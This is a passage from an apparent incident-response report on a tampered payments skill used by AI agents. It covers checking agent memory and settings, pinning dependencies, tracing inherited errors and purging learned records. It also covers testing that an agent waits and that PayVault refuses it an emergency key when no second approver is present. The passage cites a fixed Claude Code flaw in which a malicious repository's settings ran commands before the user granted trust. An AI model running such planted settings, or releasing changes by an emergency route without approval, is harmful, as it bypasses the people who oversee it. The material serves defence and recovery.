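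The team should also check the agents' memory and settings, since replacing the skill won't reverse changes there. Li and colleagues describe a flaw in Claude Code, now fixed, that let settings in a malicious repository run commands as the agent started, before the user was asked whether to trust the repository. They recommend using checksums to detect changes to settings and making settings read-only to prevent them.

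The company can restore the version from before the edit once the risk team has confirmed that it states the right rule. It should publish the old text under a higher version number, because some software blocks downgrades. Restoring the folder doesn't restore the outside packages that its scripts use. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, 99% of the skills with dependencies left at least one without a fixed version, so the team should check and pin the package behind line 6. If the company has a skill that scores proposed changes, as Yahoo does, the team should also compare that skill with a trusted copy.

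Other skills may have inherited the error, so the team looks for skills that link to the payments skill, repeat its wording or cite the same source. A service that learns skills from past work would count the 12 releases as successes, so the company needs to remove those records and rebuild anything learned from them.

Before reopening the emergency route, the team asks an agent to release a version in the test environment while no incident is open and the second approver is absent. The agent should wait, and PayVault should refuse the emergency key even if the agent asks for it.
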